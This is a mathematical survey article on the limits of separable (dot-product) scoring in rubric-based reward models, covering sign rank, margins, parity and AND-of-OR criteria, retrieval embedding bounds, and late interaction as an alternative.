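# Expressivity limits of separable scoring in reward models

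## What separate and joint scoring mean for a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a numerical score to a response, usually a text written by a language model. Developers use the scores to train language models and to choose among candidate answers. In many applications, the score should reflect a stated requirement, such as that a medical answer "states the dose in milligrams". Joint scoring feeds the response and the requirement into a single model that reads them together. Separable scoring turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) on its own, then takes the dot product of the two vectors by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Separable scoring takes much less computation when there are many responses and many requirements, but it cannot produce some patterns of scores, however much data is used in training. Researchers call this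 a limit on expressivity because it concerns what a model of a given form can represent, regardless of what it has learned.

### Reward models, criteria and rubrics

In the standard form, described in *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one real number R(x, y). The model is usually a pretrained language model with a linear layer on top that outputs this number. Annotators mark which of two responses, y₁ and y₂, they prefer for a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that they prefer y₁ to y₂ as σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices more probable.

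*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, groups the uses of such a score by when they occur. During training, reinforcement learning changes a language model (the policy) so that it produces higher-scoring responses more often. After training, best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

A single number doesn't show what was wrong with a poor response, and for many tasks developers prefer to write down what they want. A criterion is a statement that a response either meets or fails. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with a weight wᵢ for each. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the common method for turning a rubric into a reward. A judge assigns each criterion i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted sum Σ wᵢpᵢ divided by the sum of the positive weights. Criteria that describe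 faults have negative weights.

Rubrics can be long. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries with criteria from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The median summary was graded on 12 criteria, and the longest rubric had 48. About 85 percent of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, so a new question usually came with new criteria.

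### Three forms of scorer

A separable scorer has the form

s(x, y, c) = ⟨f(x, y), g(c)⟩

where c is the criterion, f and g are encoders that each output d numbers, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The prompt sits on the same side as the response. The encoder f can therefore work out in full detail whether the response answers the question, and the only thing missing from its input is the criterion.

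A joint scorer has the form

s(x, y, c) = h(x, y, c)

with one network for all three texts. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, every layer then lets the tokens (word pieces) of one text draw on the tokens of another. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives as an example the question whether a phrase on one side contradicts a claim on the other. A joint model can compare the two passages directly. Two separate encoders have to compress each side first, and a detail that drops out in compression is gone by the time of the comparison. Joint scorers include separable ones as a special case, since h could always compute f and g internally and multiply. The reverse does not hold.

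Late interaction lies between them. The encoders still run separately, but each keeps one vector per token. With u₁, u₂, … for the criterion and v₁, v₂, … for the response, the score is

s(x, y, c) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨uᵢ(c), vⱼ(x, y)⟩

The reward model matches each criterion vector to the most similar vector in the response, then sums the similarity scores. The word "milligrams" in a criterion can match "500 mg" anywhere in the response. This requires more storage and arithmetic, because a thousand-token response now has a thousand vectors.

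### Where existing reward models fall

The last layer of an ordinary scalar reward model takes the dot product of a fixed weight vector and the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. The weight vector plays the part of g(c), where the criterion c is something like "annotators would prefer this". The network still reads the prompt and response jointly, and changing the criterion requires more training.

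Multi-head models extend this to a fixed list of weight vectors. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fit five linear heads, for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, to one encoding of prompt and response, and limit each output to a scale from 1 to 5. ArmoRM, an earlier model they discuss, has heads for 19 attributes. Both models compute all their scores in one pass through the network. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) object that models of ArmoRM's type need separate training for each aspect, so they are of little use for an aspect that nobody foresaw. Replacing the fixed list with an encoder g that accepts any sentence answers this objection and produces a separable scorer in the full sense.

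The nearest well-known example is CLM-8B, a 2026 model from Stanford and NVIDIA that Roitman describes. It puts two small trained heads on a frozen language model, one for a situation and one for a candidate action, and scores the action by the similarity of the two resulting vectors. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a public rebuild whose vectors have 512 entries. CLM-8B separates situation from action rather than response from criterion, but the arithmetic is the same, as it is in reward models that give each user a vector.

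Language-model judges use joint scoring. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains a model to write long research answers, the judge receives the question, the response and one criterion in a single prompt and gives a score from 0 to 2. R3 likewise takes the rubric as part of its input and returns an explanation along with the score.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a judge that is joint, though it is easy to mistake for a separate one because its last step is a dot product with a fixed vector. The judge is a linear classifier on the internal state of a small frozen model, and that model takes the prompt, response and criterion together as one input. Whether scoring is separate or joint depends on which texts each encoder receives.

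The same experiments show that joint reading does not guarantee good judgment. Xie and colleagues compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model's verdicts on science rubrics with GPT-4o's, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. Given identical inputs, the model scored 0.443 when it wrote out its verdicts and 0.835 with the classifier on its internal state. An expressivity limit is the best that a form of scorer could do, and actual scorers of either form may fall far below it.

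### What separation saves

To score 16 responses to one prompt against a rubric of 20 criteria, a separable scorer runs the response encoder 16 times and the criterion encoder 20 times, for a total of 36 encodings. It then computes 320 dot products, which take almost no compute. A joint scorer that takes one criterion at a time needs 16 × 20 = 320 full passes.

The passes differ in length, so counting tokens gives a fairer comparison. If a prompt and response together run to 1,000 tokens and a criterion to 30, the separable scorer processes 16,600 tokens and the joint scorer 329,600, about twenty times as many. When responses are much longer than criteria, separable scoring reduces the number of tokens processed by a factor roughly equal to the number of criteria.

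Reinforcement learning multiplies these counts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 prompts per training step and eight responses per prompt, with one judge verdict for each response on each criterion. With 12 criteria per rubric, that setup would need 3,072 verdicts before each policy update.

Still, the comparison of 36 with 320 overstates the case for separation, because joint judges can also save computation. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tries both judging each criterion independently and giving the judge the entire rubric for one overall score. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) puts the rubric into the prompt as a numbered list and gets back a score for every criterion. This would reduce the example to 16 passes, though each would be longer because the judge has to write out twenty scores. Joint judges can also reuse the computation on shared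 text. Xie and colleagues cut the judging time in a training run from 24.98 hours to 2.33 by replacing an 8-billion-parameter judge, which writes out its verdicts, with their own small classifier-based judge, which still scores jointly.

### The score matrix and its rank

The scores form a matrix S with one row per criterion and one column per response. For a separable scorer, S = GF, where the rows of G are the criterion vectors and the columns of F are the response vectors. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Since G has d columns, the rank of S cannot exceed d, no matter how many criteria and responses there are.

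This ties the scores on different criteria together. Suppose d is 2 and the third criterion's vector equals twice the first minus the second. Then every possible response's score on the third criterion is twice its score on the first minus its score on the second. Any three criteria in two dimensions have some linear relation like this. A joint scorer does not have this constraint. Late interaction is not subject to the bound either, because taking a maximum is not a linear operation.

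The bound applies to exact scores, and correct yes/no verdicts can require fewer dimensions. For example, if three responses each meet a different one of three criteria and fail the other two, the table of ones and zeros has rank 3. But three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can serve as both the response vectors and the criterion vectors. Matching pairs then score 1 and all others score −½, so the sign of the score gives the right verdict with only two dimensions. The smallest rank that gets all the signs right is the table's sign rank. The gap between 1 and −½ is an example of a margin, and small errors in the vectors can eliminate a narrow one.

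A single rubric is also too small to be a problem by itself. A table of 20 criteria and 16 responses has rank at most 16, so a scorer with 512 dimensions could reproduce it exactly if its vectors only had to fit that table. But the encoders are fixed functions, and f has to produce a response vector that works for any later criterion. The relevant table therefore has a row for every criterion anyone might write. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, roughly 42 percent of the criteria occur in only one case, which suggests how open-ended that set is.

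A huge table can still have a low rank if its rows largely repeat each other. Perhaps they do, because good responses tend to meet most criteria. Yazdani and colleagues fit a model based on this assumption. Each response has one quality number z, each criterion has a difficulty b and a positive discrimination a, and the chance of meeting the criterion rises with a(z − b). That expression is the dot product of (z, 1) and (a, −ab), so the table of its values has rank at most 2.

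They then hid one criterion at a time and predicted its verdicts from the response's other verdicts. Given one "met" and one "failed" verdict from anywhere in the data, the model ranked them correctly 79.5 percent of the time. A version that ignored the response and used only the wording of the prompt and criterion reached 74.1 percent. When both verdicts came from the same criterion, so that only differences between responses could help, the model was correct 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the shortfall must be noise, since the model estimates quality from a few verdicts, and the experiment does not measure matrix rank. The results suggest that one general quality is a poor substitute for the separate criteria of a rubric.

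### Why a single criterion costs nothing

For one fixed criterion, a separable scorer loses nothing at all. Take any joint scorer h and any criterion c. Let the response encoder output the single number f(x, y) = h(x, y, c), and let g(c) = 1. The dot product equals the joint score for every prompt and response, and the dimension is one. It makes no difference how intricate the criterion is. "The proof contains no circular step" fits into one dimension as easily as "the answer is polite", because f has read the whole prompt and response and may be as large a network as h. (If the vectors must have length one, a second entry is needed to make up the length, and two dimensions hold any score between −1 and 1.)

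A list of k fixed criteria needs at most k dimensions, one for each, as in a multi-head model. A fixed rubric can need fewer. If the reward is a weighted sum of raw dot products, then Σ wᵢ⟨f(x, y), g(cᵢ)⟩ equals ⟨f(x, y), Σ wᵢg(cᵢ)⟩, so the whole rubric reduces to a single criterion with one vector. Many rubric rewards convert each score to a probability before adding, which prevents this reduction.

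A dot product can express any single property of a response, given the right response encoder, though training may fail to find that encoder. Expressivity becomes a limit only when one response encoder has to handle more criteria than it has dimensions, or criteria that did not exist when training ended. A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of overall preference, where the criterion never changes, is therefore not evidence for or against this limit.

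### From document retrieval to rewards

Much of what is known about separable scorers comes from document retrieval, the task of finding the texts in a collection that answer a search query. The query corresponds to the criterion and the document to the response. Retrieval researchers call the separable scorer a dual encoder or bi-encoder and the joint scorer a cross-encoder. Accuracies measured in retrieval carry over less well to reward models than theorems about rank, which apply unchanged because the rank of a matrix does not depend on what its rows represent.

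A search engine has a fixed corpus, so it encodes each document once and reuses the vector for every later query. Its developers can also test the encoder on the same documents it will serve. When a reward model is used to train a policy, the policy generates new responses at every step, and training pushes it towards responses the scorer rates highly. Each response vector is useful for only one rubric, so the only vectors that might be worth storing are those of criteria that recur.

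The retrieval and rubric tables also differ in how many of their entries are "yes". A typical query has a few relevant documents among millions, and a retriever succeeds if it ranks those few first. In a rubric table, most responses may meet a given criterion. In the main training run of Xie and colleagues, the policy's rubric score, the weighted share of criteria it met, rose from 0.232 to 0.643, so the same kind of table went from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" within one run. A theorem that assumes two relevant documents per query has little bearing on such a table. Criteria can also require that a response leave something out. Of the 41,180 criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?*, 12,218 described content to avoid, which people seldom specify in a search query.

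A reward model's response encoder has an advantage over a document encoder, which has to produce vectors that work for any query. The response encoder's input includes the prompt, which narrows down what the criteria are likely to be about. If the prompt asks about paracetamol for a child, for example, a criterion about the dose is likely, and a well-trained encoder can use more of the vector to represent the dose.

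## How many dimensions a dot product needs

The number of dimensions a separable scorer needs to give correct yes/no verdicts depends on the pattern of the verdicts. When a response has twenty yes/no features, some families of criteria need 21 dimensions and others need more than a thousand.

### Sign rank and margin

For a fixed prompt, consider a table with +1 where a response meets a criterion and −1 where it does not. The sign rank of this table is the smallest d for which some d-dimensional criterion vectors g(c) and response vectors f(y) have dot products that all match the table's signs (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026, *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*). If the sign rank exceeds d, no separable scorer with d dimensions gets every verdict right. This holds for encoders of any size with d-dimensional outputs, and even for a lookup table with a hand-picked vector for every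 text.

The definition puts the boundary between yes and no at zero, but using another threshold makes little difference. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any vectors that work with a different threshold into vectors one entry longer that work with zero.

Sign rank does not measure how far the scores are from zero, and a 1985 construction by Alon, Frankl and Rödl illustrates the problem. If at most k of n responses meet each criterion, we can assign the responses to points t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ on a line and give response i the vector (1, tᵢ, tᵢ², …, tᵢ²ᵏ). Its dot product with a criterion vector is a polynomial in tᵢ of degree at most 2k, whose coefficients are the entries of the criterion vector. For each criterion, the verdicts change sign at most 2k times along the line, since each response that meets the criterion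 adds at most two changes. A polynomial of degree 2k can change sign at any 2k points, so some criterion vector gives every score the correct sign. Therefore 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of responses.

The margin of a set of unit-length vectors is the largest m such that every "yes" scores at least m and every "no" at most −m. Bangachev and colleagues calculate that the polynomial construction guarantees a margin of (2n)⁻²ᵏ(2k)^(−1/4). For two relevant responses in a thousand, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding could flip verdicts at such a margin. (The formula is a floor, and the true margin may be larger.)

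The same work gives two reasons to want a wide margin. If a change in the text moves the encoder's vector by at most L times the size of the change, then with a margin of m, no change smaller than m/L can flip a verdict. Vectors also take fewer bits to store when the margin is wide. Rounding every vector to the nearest member of a shared list of (1 + 8/m)ᵈ vectors preserves at least half the margin. Each rounded vector then takes about 6 bits per dimension when m is 0.1 and about 47 bits per dimension when m is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

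Real scores are often close together. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) reports an experiment that kept document vectors at full precision and reduced the numerical precision of only the query encoder. The top result changed for 18.9 to 53.6 percent of queries, depending on the dataset. These figures don't measure errors, because a new top result may be as good as the old one. Larger models are somewhat less affected. In one model family, a thirteenfold increase in parameters cut the rate of changed top results from 33.4 to 21.3 percent.

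### Checklists and parities

Suppose that a response has p features of the yes/no kind: it gives a dose, cites a source, mentions side effects, and so on. Let qᵢ be +1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is absent. A checklist criterion requires all the features in some set S, which has |S| members. Take

f(y) = (q₁, q₂, …, q_p, 1)

and let g(c) have a 1 for each feature in S, a 0 for every other feature, and 1 − |S| as its last entry. The dot product equals 1 minus twice the number of missing features, so it is 1 for a complete response and −1 or lower for any other.

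Twenty features allow about a million checklists (2²⁰) and as many kinds of response, and 21 dimensions are enough for all of them. With the vectors scaled to length one, the margin is 0.08 for a checklist of three features and 0.011 for all twenty. Criteria such as "at least three of these five" also compare a weighted sum with a threshold, so they fit into the same 21 dimensions with a different last entry. Fewer than 21 dimensions are not enough for all the checklists. A response meets a checklist when none of the features it lacks are on the checklist, and *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) reports that the table of which sets of p items overlap has sign rank exactly p + 1.

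A parity criterion requires a response to have an odd number of the features in S. For two features, this means exactly one of them. The opposite criterion, which requires both features or neither, is an ordinary thing to ask for, as in "Warns about liver damage exactly when it recommends paracetamol". It is hard to imagine a rubric with a parity item over seven features, and long parities are mainly useful as a worst case.

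With the 21-entry vector above, the scorer can't represent the parity criterion even for two features. Suppose four responses cover every combination of those features and are otherwise identical. For any criterion vector, the scores of the response with both features and the response with neither add up to the same total as the scores of the two responses with exactly one. The parity criterion requires the first sum to be negative and the second to be positive, which is impossible because they are equal.

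Adding the product q₁q₂ to f(y) as another entry solves this, since the product is −1 when exactly one of the features is present. But the response encoder then has to compute the interaction without the criterion as input. In any separable scorer, the score for a fixed criterion is a weighted sum of the entries of f(y), so any interaction between features that affects the verdict must come from those entries. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a 512-entry vector with one entry per product has room for all the pairs but not all the triples. A joint scorer can read the criterion first, find the features it lists, and count them.

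Perhaps a cleverer encoding could fit more parities into the vector, since only the signs matter. Jürgen Forster's theorem of 2002 limits how far this can go. For a table A with n rows and n columns,

sign rank of A ≥ n / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖, the operator norm, is the largest factor by which multiplying by A can stretch a vector. The table of all parities has n = 2ᵖ. Any two different parity criteria agree on exactly half of the feature combinations, so the rows are perpendicular to each other. A table of this kind is called a Hadamard matrix, and it stretches every vector by exactly √n. Its sign rank is therefore at least √n, or 2^(p/2), which is 1,024 for twenty features and 4,096 for twenty-four.

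The proof relies on Forster's result that response vectors in general position can be transformed into unit vectors spread evenly in all directions, with the criterion vectors adjusted to keep every verdict the same. "Evenly" means that the squared dot products of the response vectors with any unit vector average 1/d. Multiplying each of the n² dot products by its verdict, +1 or −1, makes every term positive. Each term is also at least as large as its own square, because dot products of unit vectors never exceed 1, so the terms sum to at least n²/d. The sum is at most n‖A‖, by the definition of the operator norm, so d is at least n/‖A‖.

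Extra dimensions would not give the parities a large margin either. Bangachev and colleagues prove an upper bound on the margin of any table, and the bound holds in every dimension. For the parity table, the bound is 2^(−p/2), or about 0.001 for twenty features, which is less than a tenth of the smallest checklist margin.

These results assume that the scorer makes no mistakes. Bindua and colleagues study a version of sign rank that allows errors. The response vectors stay fixed, and for each criterion and each weighting of the responses, some criterion vector must err on at most a fraction ε of the weight. For fixed ε, the parity table, which is the best-known hard table, then needs at most p^(O(√p)) dimensions. For large p, this is far less than 2^(p/2), the lower bound for error-free scoring. The table still needs at least a constant times p dimensions. The new upper bound is not useful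 for twenty features, because even with the hidden constant set to 1 it gives about 660,000 dimensions, while that lower bound is only 1,024.

### Separating every small set of responses

Retrieval researchers usually start from a different table. A corpus has n documents, each query has k relevant ones, and the retriever should be able to return any set of k. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, require that every relevant document outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, with all vectors of length one. They prove that

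d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

To see why, let S and T be different sets with query vectors u_S and u_T. Some document i belongs only to S and some document j only to T. Document i scores at least 2γ higher than j on the query for S, and j scores at least 2γ higher than i on the query for T. Adding the two inequalities gives ⟨u_S − u_T, vᵢ − vⱼ⟩ ≥ 4γ. The difference vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2, so u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the C(n, k) query vectors therefore do not overlap, and all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Since volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, C(n, k) · γᵈ is at most (1 + γ)ᵈ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

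Weller and colleagues evaluate the bound at γ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2, which they consider typical of models in use. The table below gives three of their values for a million documents, along with the 2k + 1 dimensions that correct signs require and the widest gap possible in any number of dimensions. The formula for that gap, n/√(k(n − 1)(n − k)), comes from *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* by Wang, Yin and colleagues.

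| Relevant documents (k) | Dimensions for correct signs | Lower bound for a gap of 0.2 | Widest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 21 | 52 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 201 | 425 | 0.10 |

The last column weakens part of Weller and colleagues' case. They point out that the bound exceeds the dimensions in common use when k and n are large, and they give a bound of 3,296 for k = 1,000 in a million documents. But once k is above about 25, no scorer can achieve a gap of 0.2 on every set, however many dimensions it has. For k = 100 the widest achievable gap is 0.1, and at that gap the bound falls from 425 to 335. For k = 1,000 the widest achievable gap is about 0.03.

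Bangachev and colleagues start from the opposite puzzle, which is why retrievers with about a thousand dimensions work as well as they do on billions of documents. Let m* be the best margin that a table allows with unlimited dimensions. They prove that a dimension of order

(m*)⁻² · log n

is enough to come within any chosen percentage of m*. If there are fewer queries than documents, the number of queries replaces n. When each query has k relevant documents, m* is at least about 1/(2√k), so a dimension of order k log n is enough. They also prove that if the table contains every set of k, a margin of that size requires a dimension of order k log(n/k). For ten documents in a million, k log(n/k) is 115, to be multiplied by an unknown constant.

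Their proof projects the ideal vectors at random into fewer dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection roughly preserves the lengths of M vectors if the new dimension is of order log M. Earlier work used this to preserve the dot product of every query with every document, so the dimension depended on the number of both. Bangachev and colleagues project only the document vectors. If each document vector is multiplied by its verdict for a given query, a query vector with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting signed vectors has length at least m. It is enough to check averages of about 1/m² vectors at a time. For n documents, there are at most (2n) to the power 1/m² of these, up to constants. The logarithm of this count is of order m⁻² log n, so a dimension of that order is enough.

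For a reward model scoring a given pool of responses, a million criteria need no more dimensions than a thousand, provided the best margin stays the same. Response vectors with a good margin can also handle some criteria that nobody planned for. If the vectors separate every set of ten responses with a margin of 0.158, close to the best possible, then each set of up to 13 responses has a criterion vector that separates it.

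The theorem establishes how the required dimension grows, but it does not give a practical value for d. For two relevant documents in a million and a margin half the best possible, the constants in the proof give a dimension in the millions, which is more than the number of documents. The lower bounds, which have explicit constants, do not rule out a scorer with several hundred dimensions when k is small.

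Wang, Yin and colleagues conclude that embedding models are not limited by having too few dimensions. This seems right for small k. The theorems of Weller and colleagues and of Bangachev and colleagues are compatible, and at achievable gaps both allow small sets of relevant documents to fit in the dimensions that retrievers already have. Weller and colleagues' other evidence, from directly optimized vectors and a test collection called LIMIT, concerns which vectors training finds rather than which vectors exist.

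### Ranking, and what too few dimensions can cost

Best-of-n sampling needs the best response at the top, and a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly" admits of degrees. Putting responses in order is harder than dividing them into two groups. If all k responses meet a criterion, there is nothing to separate, and one dimension is enough for the verdicts. Rozonoyer, You and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Ranking*, prove that a dual encoder cannot produce every possible ordering of k documents if its dimension is below

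ln k! / (2 ln k)

which is slightly less than k/2 for large k. The argument is a count. There are k! orderings, but k points in d dimensions have at most k²ᵈ different orderings by distance from a movable query point. For unit vectors, the nearest document is also the one with the highest dot product, so the result covers the scorers discussed here.

The bound is about 40 dimensions for 100 documents and 428 for 1,000. For the 16 responses a training step might compare, it is only 6. The bound doesn't include a margin between scores, so a usable ranking may need more dimensions. On the other hand, it assumes that every ordering of the documents is correct for some query. Criteria for a medical answer would produce far fewer orderings, because many criteria favour the same thorough responses.

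*Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) shows that a scorer with too few dimensions can, in the worst case, do barely better than random guessing. The paper considers comparisons of the form "item i is closer to j than to k", where i may be a query and j and k documents. For every D of 240 or more, there is a set of comparisons that some embedding in D dimensions satisfies completely, while every embedding with fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions satisfies barely more than half.

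The proof uses random comparisons, and their number is proportional to D times the number of items. If there are few enough, they contain no contradictions, such as a cycle of distances each smaller than the next, and D dimensions can satisfy them all. An embedding with far fewer dimensions has too little freedom to fit that many random answers. The theorem is about memorizing noise, so it gives little reason to expect a collapse on criteria with any regularity.

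Arvanitakis and colleagues connect the theorem to experiments by other researchers on six text encoders and 26 tasks. Removing a random half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10 percent, and performance fell steeply at around 90 percent removal. The theorem is consistent with this pattern, but so are other explanations, such as the encoders spreading the same information over many entries.

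### When half of all responses meet a criterion

The results on small sets assume that k is much smaller than n, which may not be true for rubrics. If k is half of n, the guarantee of 2k + 1 dimensions becomes n + 1, which is useless because n dimensions are always enough for n responses.

The bound of Weller and colleagues holds for any k below n. Suppose that for every half of 1,000 responses there were a criterion that exactly those 500 meet. The widest possible gap would be 0.06, and the bound at that gap is 198 dimensions. If there were a criterion for every subset, whatever its size, 999 dimensions would be necessary. This follows from Radon's theorem, which says that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be divided into two groups that no flat boundary separates. But 1,000 responses have more than 10²⁹⁹ halves, and no collection of rubrics will ever contain criteria for more than a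 tiny fraction of them.

A table with a high proportion of "yes" entries can still need few dimensions. A criterion that nearly every response meets needs as many dimensions as one that nearly every response fails, because negating the criterion vector swaps the verdicts. The number of dimensions in the polynomial construction depends on the number of sign changes along the line, not on the number of responses that meet the criterion. Suppose that the responses run from worst to best and each criterion is met from some point onward. Every row then has at most one sign change, and two dimensions are enough even if half of all the entries are "yes". The model that Yazdani and colleagues fitted to rubric verdicts, with one quality number per response, has this structure.

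For the twenty features, 21 dimensions are enough to handle all criteria of the form "more than half of the features in S", where S has an odd number of members. The parity criteria together need at least 1,024 dimensions, even though exactly half of the feature combinations meet each criterion in both families (apart from the empty parity).

Most of what is known about dense tables in general comes from counting. There are 2^(n²) tables of yes/no verdicts with n rows and n columns, and only about 2^(nd log n) of them, up to a constant in the exponent, have sign rank d or less. Most tables therefore need a dimension of order n/log n. Tolerating errors does not lower this requirement much. Bindua and colleagues find that a random table, unlike the parity table, still needs order n/log² n dimensions for any fixed error rate below one half.

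Real criteria are not random, but a family of criteria can be easy to learn from examples and still need many dimensions in a dot product. Learning theorists determine how many examples a learner needs using the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of responses on which the criteria produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The VC dimension is never larger than the sign rank, and when it is 1, the sign rank is at most 3. A VC dimension of 2 does not guarantee a low sign rank. Alon and colleagues prove that some tables with n rows, n columns and a VC dimension of 2 have a sign rank of √n, up to a logarithmic factor.

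### From worst cases to actual criteria

A lower bound on sign rank shows that some criterion and some response will get the wrong verdict, regardless of the training data or the size of the encoders. It does not identify the pair or give the number of errors. The figure of 1,024 dimensions for twenty features is also based on the full set of about a million parities. A fixed list of 500 parities would need at most 500 dimensions.

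Standard methods can efficiently compute Bangachev and colleagues' upper bound on the margin for a given table of verdicts, because the bound is the solution of a convex optimization problem. For sign rank, Alon and colleagues give an algorithm whose answer can be off by a factor of order n/log n, which is almost the whole range of possible values. Random tables need many dimensions even if errors are allowed, but as of May 2026 Bindua and colleagues knew of no explicit family of tables for which anyone had proved that this requirement grows as a power of the table's size.

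A developer could collect verdicts on thousands of responses and compute the margin bound. A low value would mean that no separable scorer can handle that table of verdicts robustly. A high value would be weaker evidence, because it covers only the sampled responses and criteria and doesn't show whether training will find the vectors. For example, the criterion about paracetamol and liver damage needs just one product of two features in the response vector, but whether a given 512-dimensional model has that product or an equivalent depends on its training.

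## Criteria that combine several conditions

The criterion "Gives the dose in milligrams or millilitres, and either states a daily maximum or does not suggest a second painkiller" has two requirements, and a response can meet each in two ways. The general form, called an AND of ORs, has m requirements, and a response must satisfy at least one of L options for each.

The 21-entry vector for twenty features can represent any checklist or any list of alternatives, but combining the two forms can require far more entries. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that a separable scorer needs a dimension exponential in m to represent some tables of AND-of-OR verdicts, while late interaction needs storage that grows only as a power of m.

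### One vector per requirement

The late-interaction scorer is simple enough to build by hand. Suppose a response has N yes/no features. The response encoder outputs one vector per feature. The vector for feature j has +1 at position j if the feature is present, −1 if it is absent, and zeros everywhere else.

The criterion encoder outputs m vectors, one per requirement. Each has 1/√L at the position of every feature whose presence satisfies the requirement, −1/√L at the position of every feature whose absence satisfies it, and 0 elsewhere. The dot product of a requirement vector with a feature vector is then 1/√L if the feature's presence or absence in the response satisfies the requirement, −1/√L if it does not, and 0 if the requirement does not involve that feature.

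Late interaction keeps the largest of these dot products. The maximum is 1/√L if the response satisfies at least one option and 0 if it satisfies none, so it acts as the OR. The sum of the m maxima is m/√L when every requirement holds and at most (m − 1)/√L otherwise, so a threshold between these two values acts as the AND.

For the painkiller criterion, m and L are both 2, and the four features are milligrams, millilitres, a daily maximum and a second painkiller. The requirement vectors are (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. The table gives the scores of four responses.

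| Response | Milligrams | Millilitres | Daily maximum | Second painkiller | First match | Second match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| B | no | yes | no | no | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| D | no | no | yes | no | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Responses A and B meet the criterion, and any threshold between 0.71 and 1.41 classifies the responses correctly. Response C stays below the threshold because it gets no extra credit for giving the dose in both units.

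A single vector that only lists the features cannot do this, for the same reason it cannot represent a parity. Each feature occurs exactly once across A and B, and exactly once across C and D, so the two pairs always have the same total score.

Products of features solve the problem, as they did for parities. The score is computed by counting the satisfied options of each requirement and multiplying the counts. It is positive only if every requirement has at least one satisfied option. For m requirements, the score expands into a weighted sum of products of up to m features, so a response vector with one entry per product is enough. With twenty features, this vector has 211 entries for two requirements, 1,351 for three and 21,700 for five. Late interaction stores twenty vectors of twenty entries, or 400 numbers, for any number of requirements.

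### Why a better encoder does not help

*The Sign-Rank of AC0* (Razborov and Sherstov, 2008) gives evidence that the product vector is close to the best possible design. In the paper's table, each of m requirements has m² possible options. The response has some of the options, the criterion accepts some, and the requirement holds if at least one option is in both sets. The paper proves that the sign rank is 2^Ω(m), where Ω(m) means at least some fixed positive multiple of m. The product vector needs (m²)ᵐ = 2^(2m log₂ m) entries here, so its exponent exceeds the one in the lower bound only by a logarithmic factor and an unknown constant factor. Formulas with fewer alternating layers of AND and OR need at most a polynomial number of dimensions.

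The proof builds on a result of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about products. Take a criterion with m requirements and 4m² options for each, and suppose that some weighted sum of products of features has the right sign for every response. Let r be the largest number of features in any product. Shuffling the options within a requirement does not change whether a response meets the criterion, so we can replace the sum by its average over all shuffles. This average is a polynomial of degree at most r in the m counts of how many options the response satisfies for each requirement.

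For each whole number z from 0 to 2m, take a response that satisfies (z − 2i + 1)² options of requirement i. Each requirement has 4m² options because these counts never exceed 4m². If z is odd, exactly one count is zero and the response fails, and if z is even, no count is zero and the response passes. The polynomial therefore changes sign 2m times, so its degree in z is at least 2m. That degree is also at most 2r, so r is at least m.

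This argument has no hidden constants. For five requirements with 100 options each, a response vector fails if each of its entries depends on at most four features. But a neural network's output can depend on every feature at once, and a single such entry is enough for one fixed criterion.

To rule out all encoders, Razborov and Sherstov let the criterion choose which features its options refer to. They divide the features into blocks, and each option of a criterion specifies one feature from its own block and whether that feature must be present or absent. The response encoder must use the same vector for every possible choice. Sherstov's pattern matrix method then turns the limit on products into a limit on dimension. Agarwal and colleagues use this lower bound unchanged and contribute the late-interaction scorer, which handles the same table with m vectors per criterion and N per response.

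### Approximating scores and preserving order

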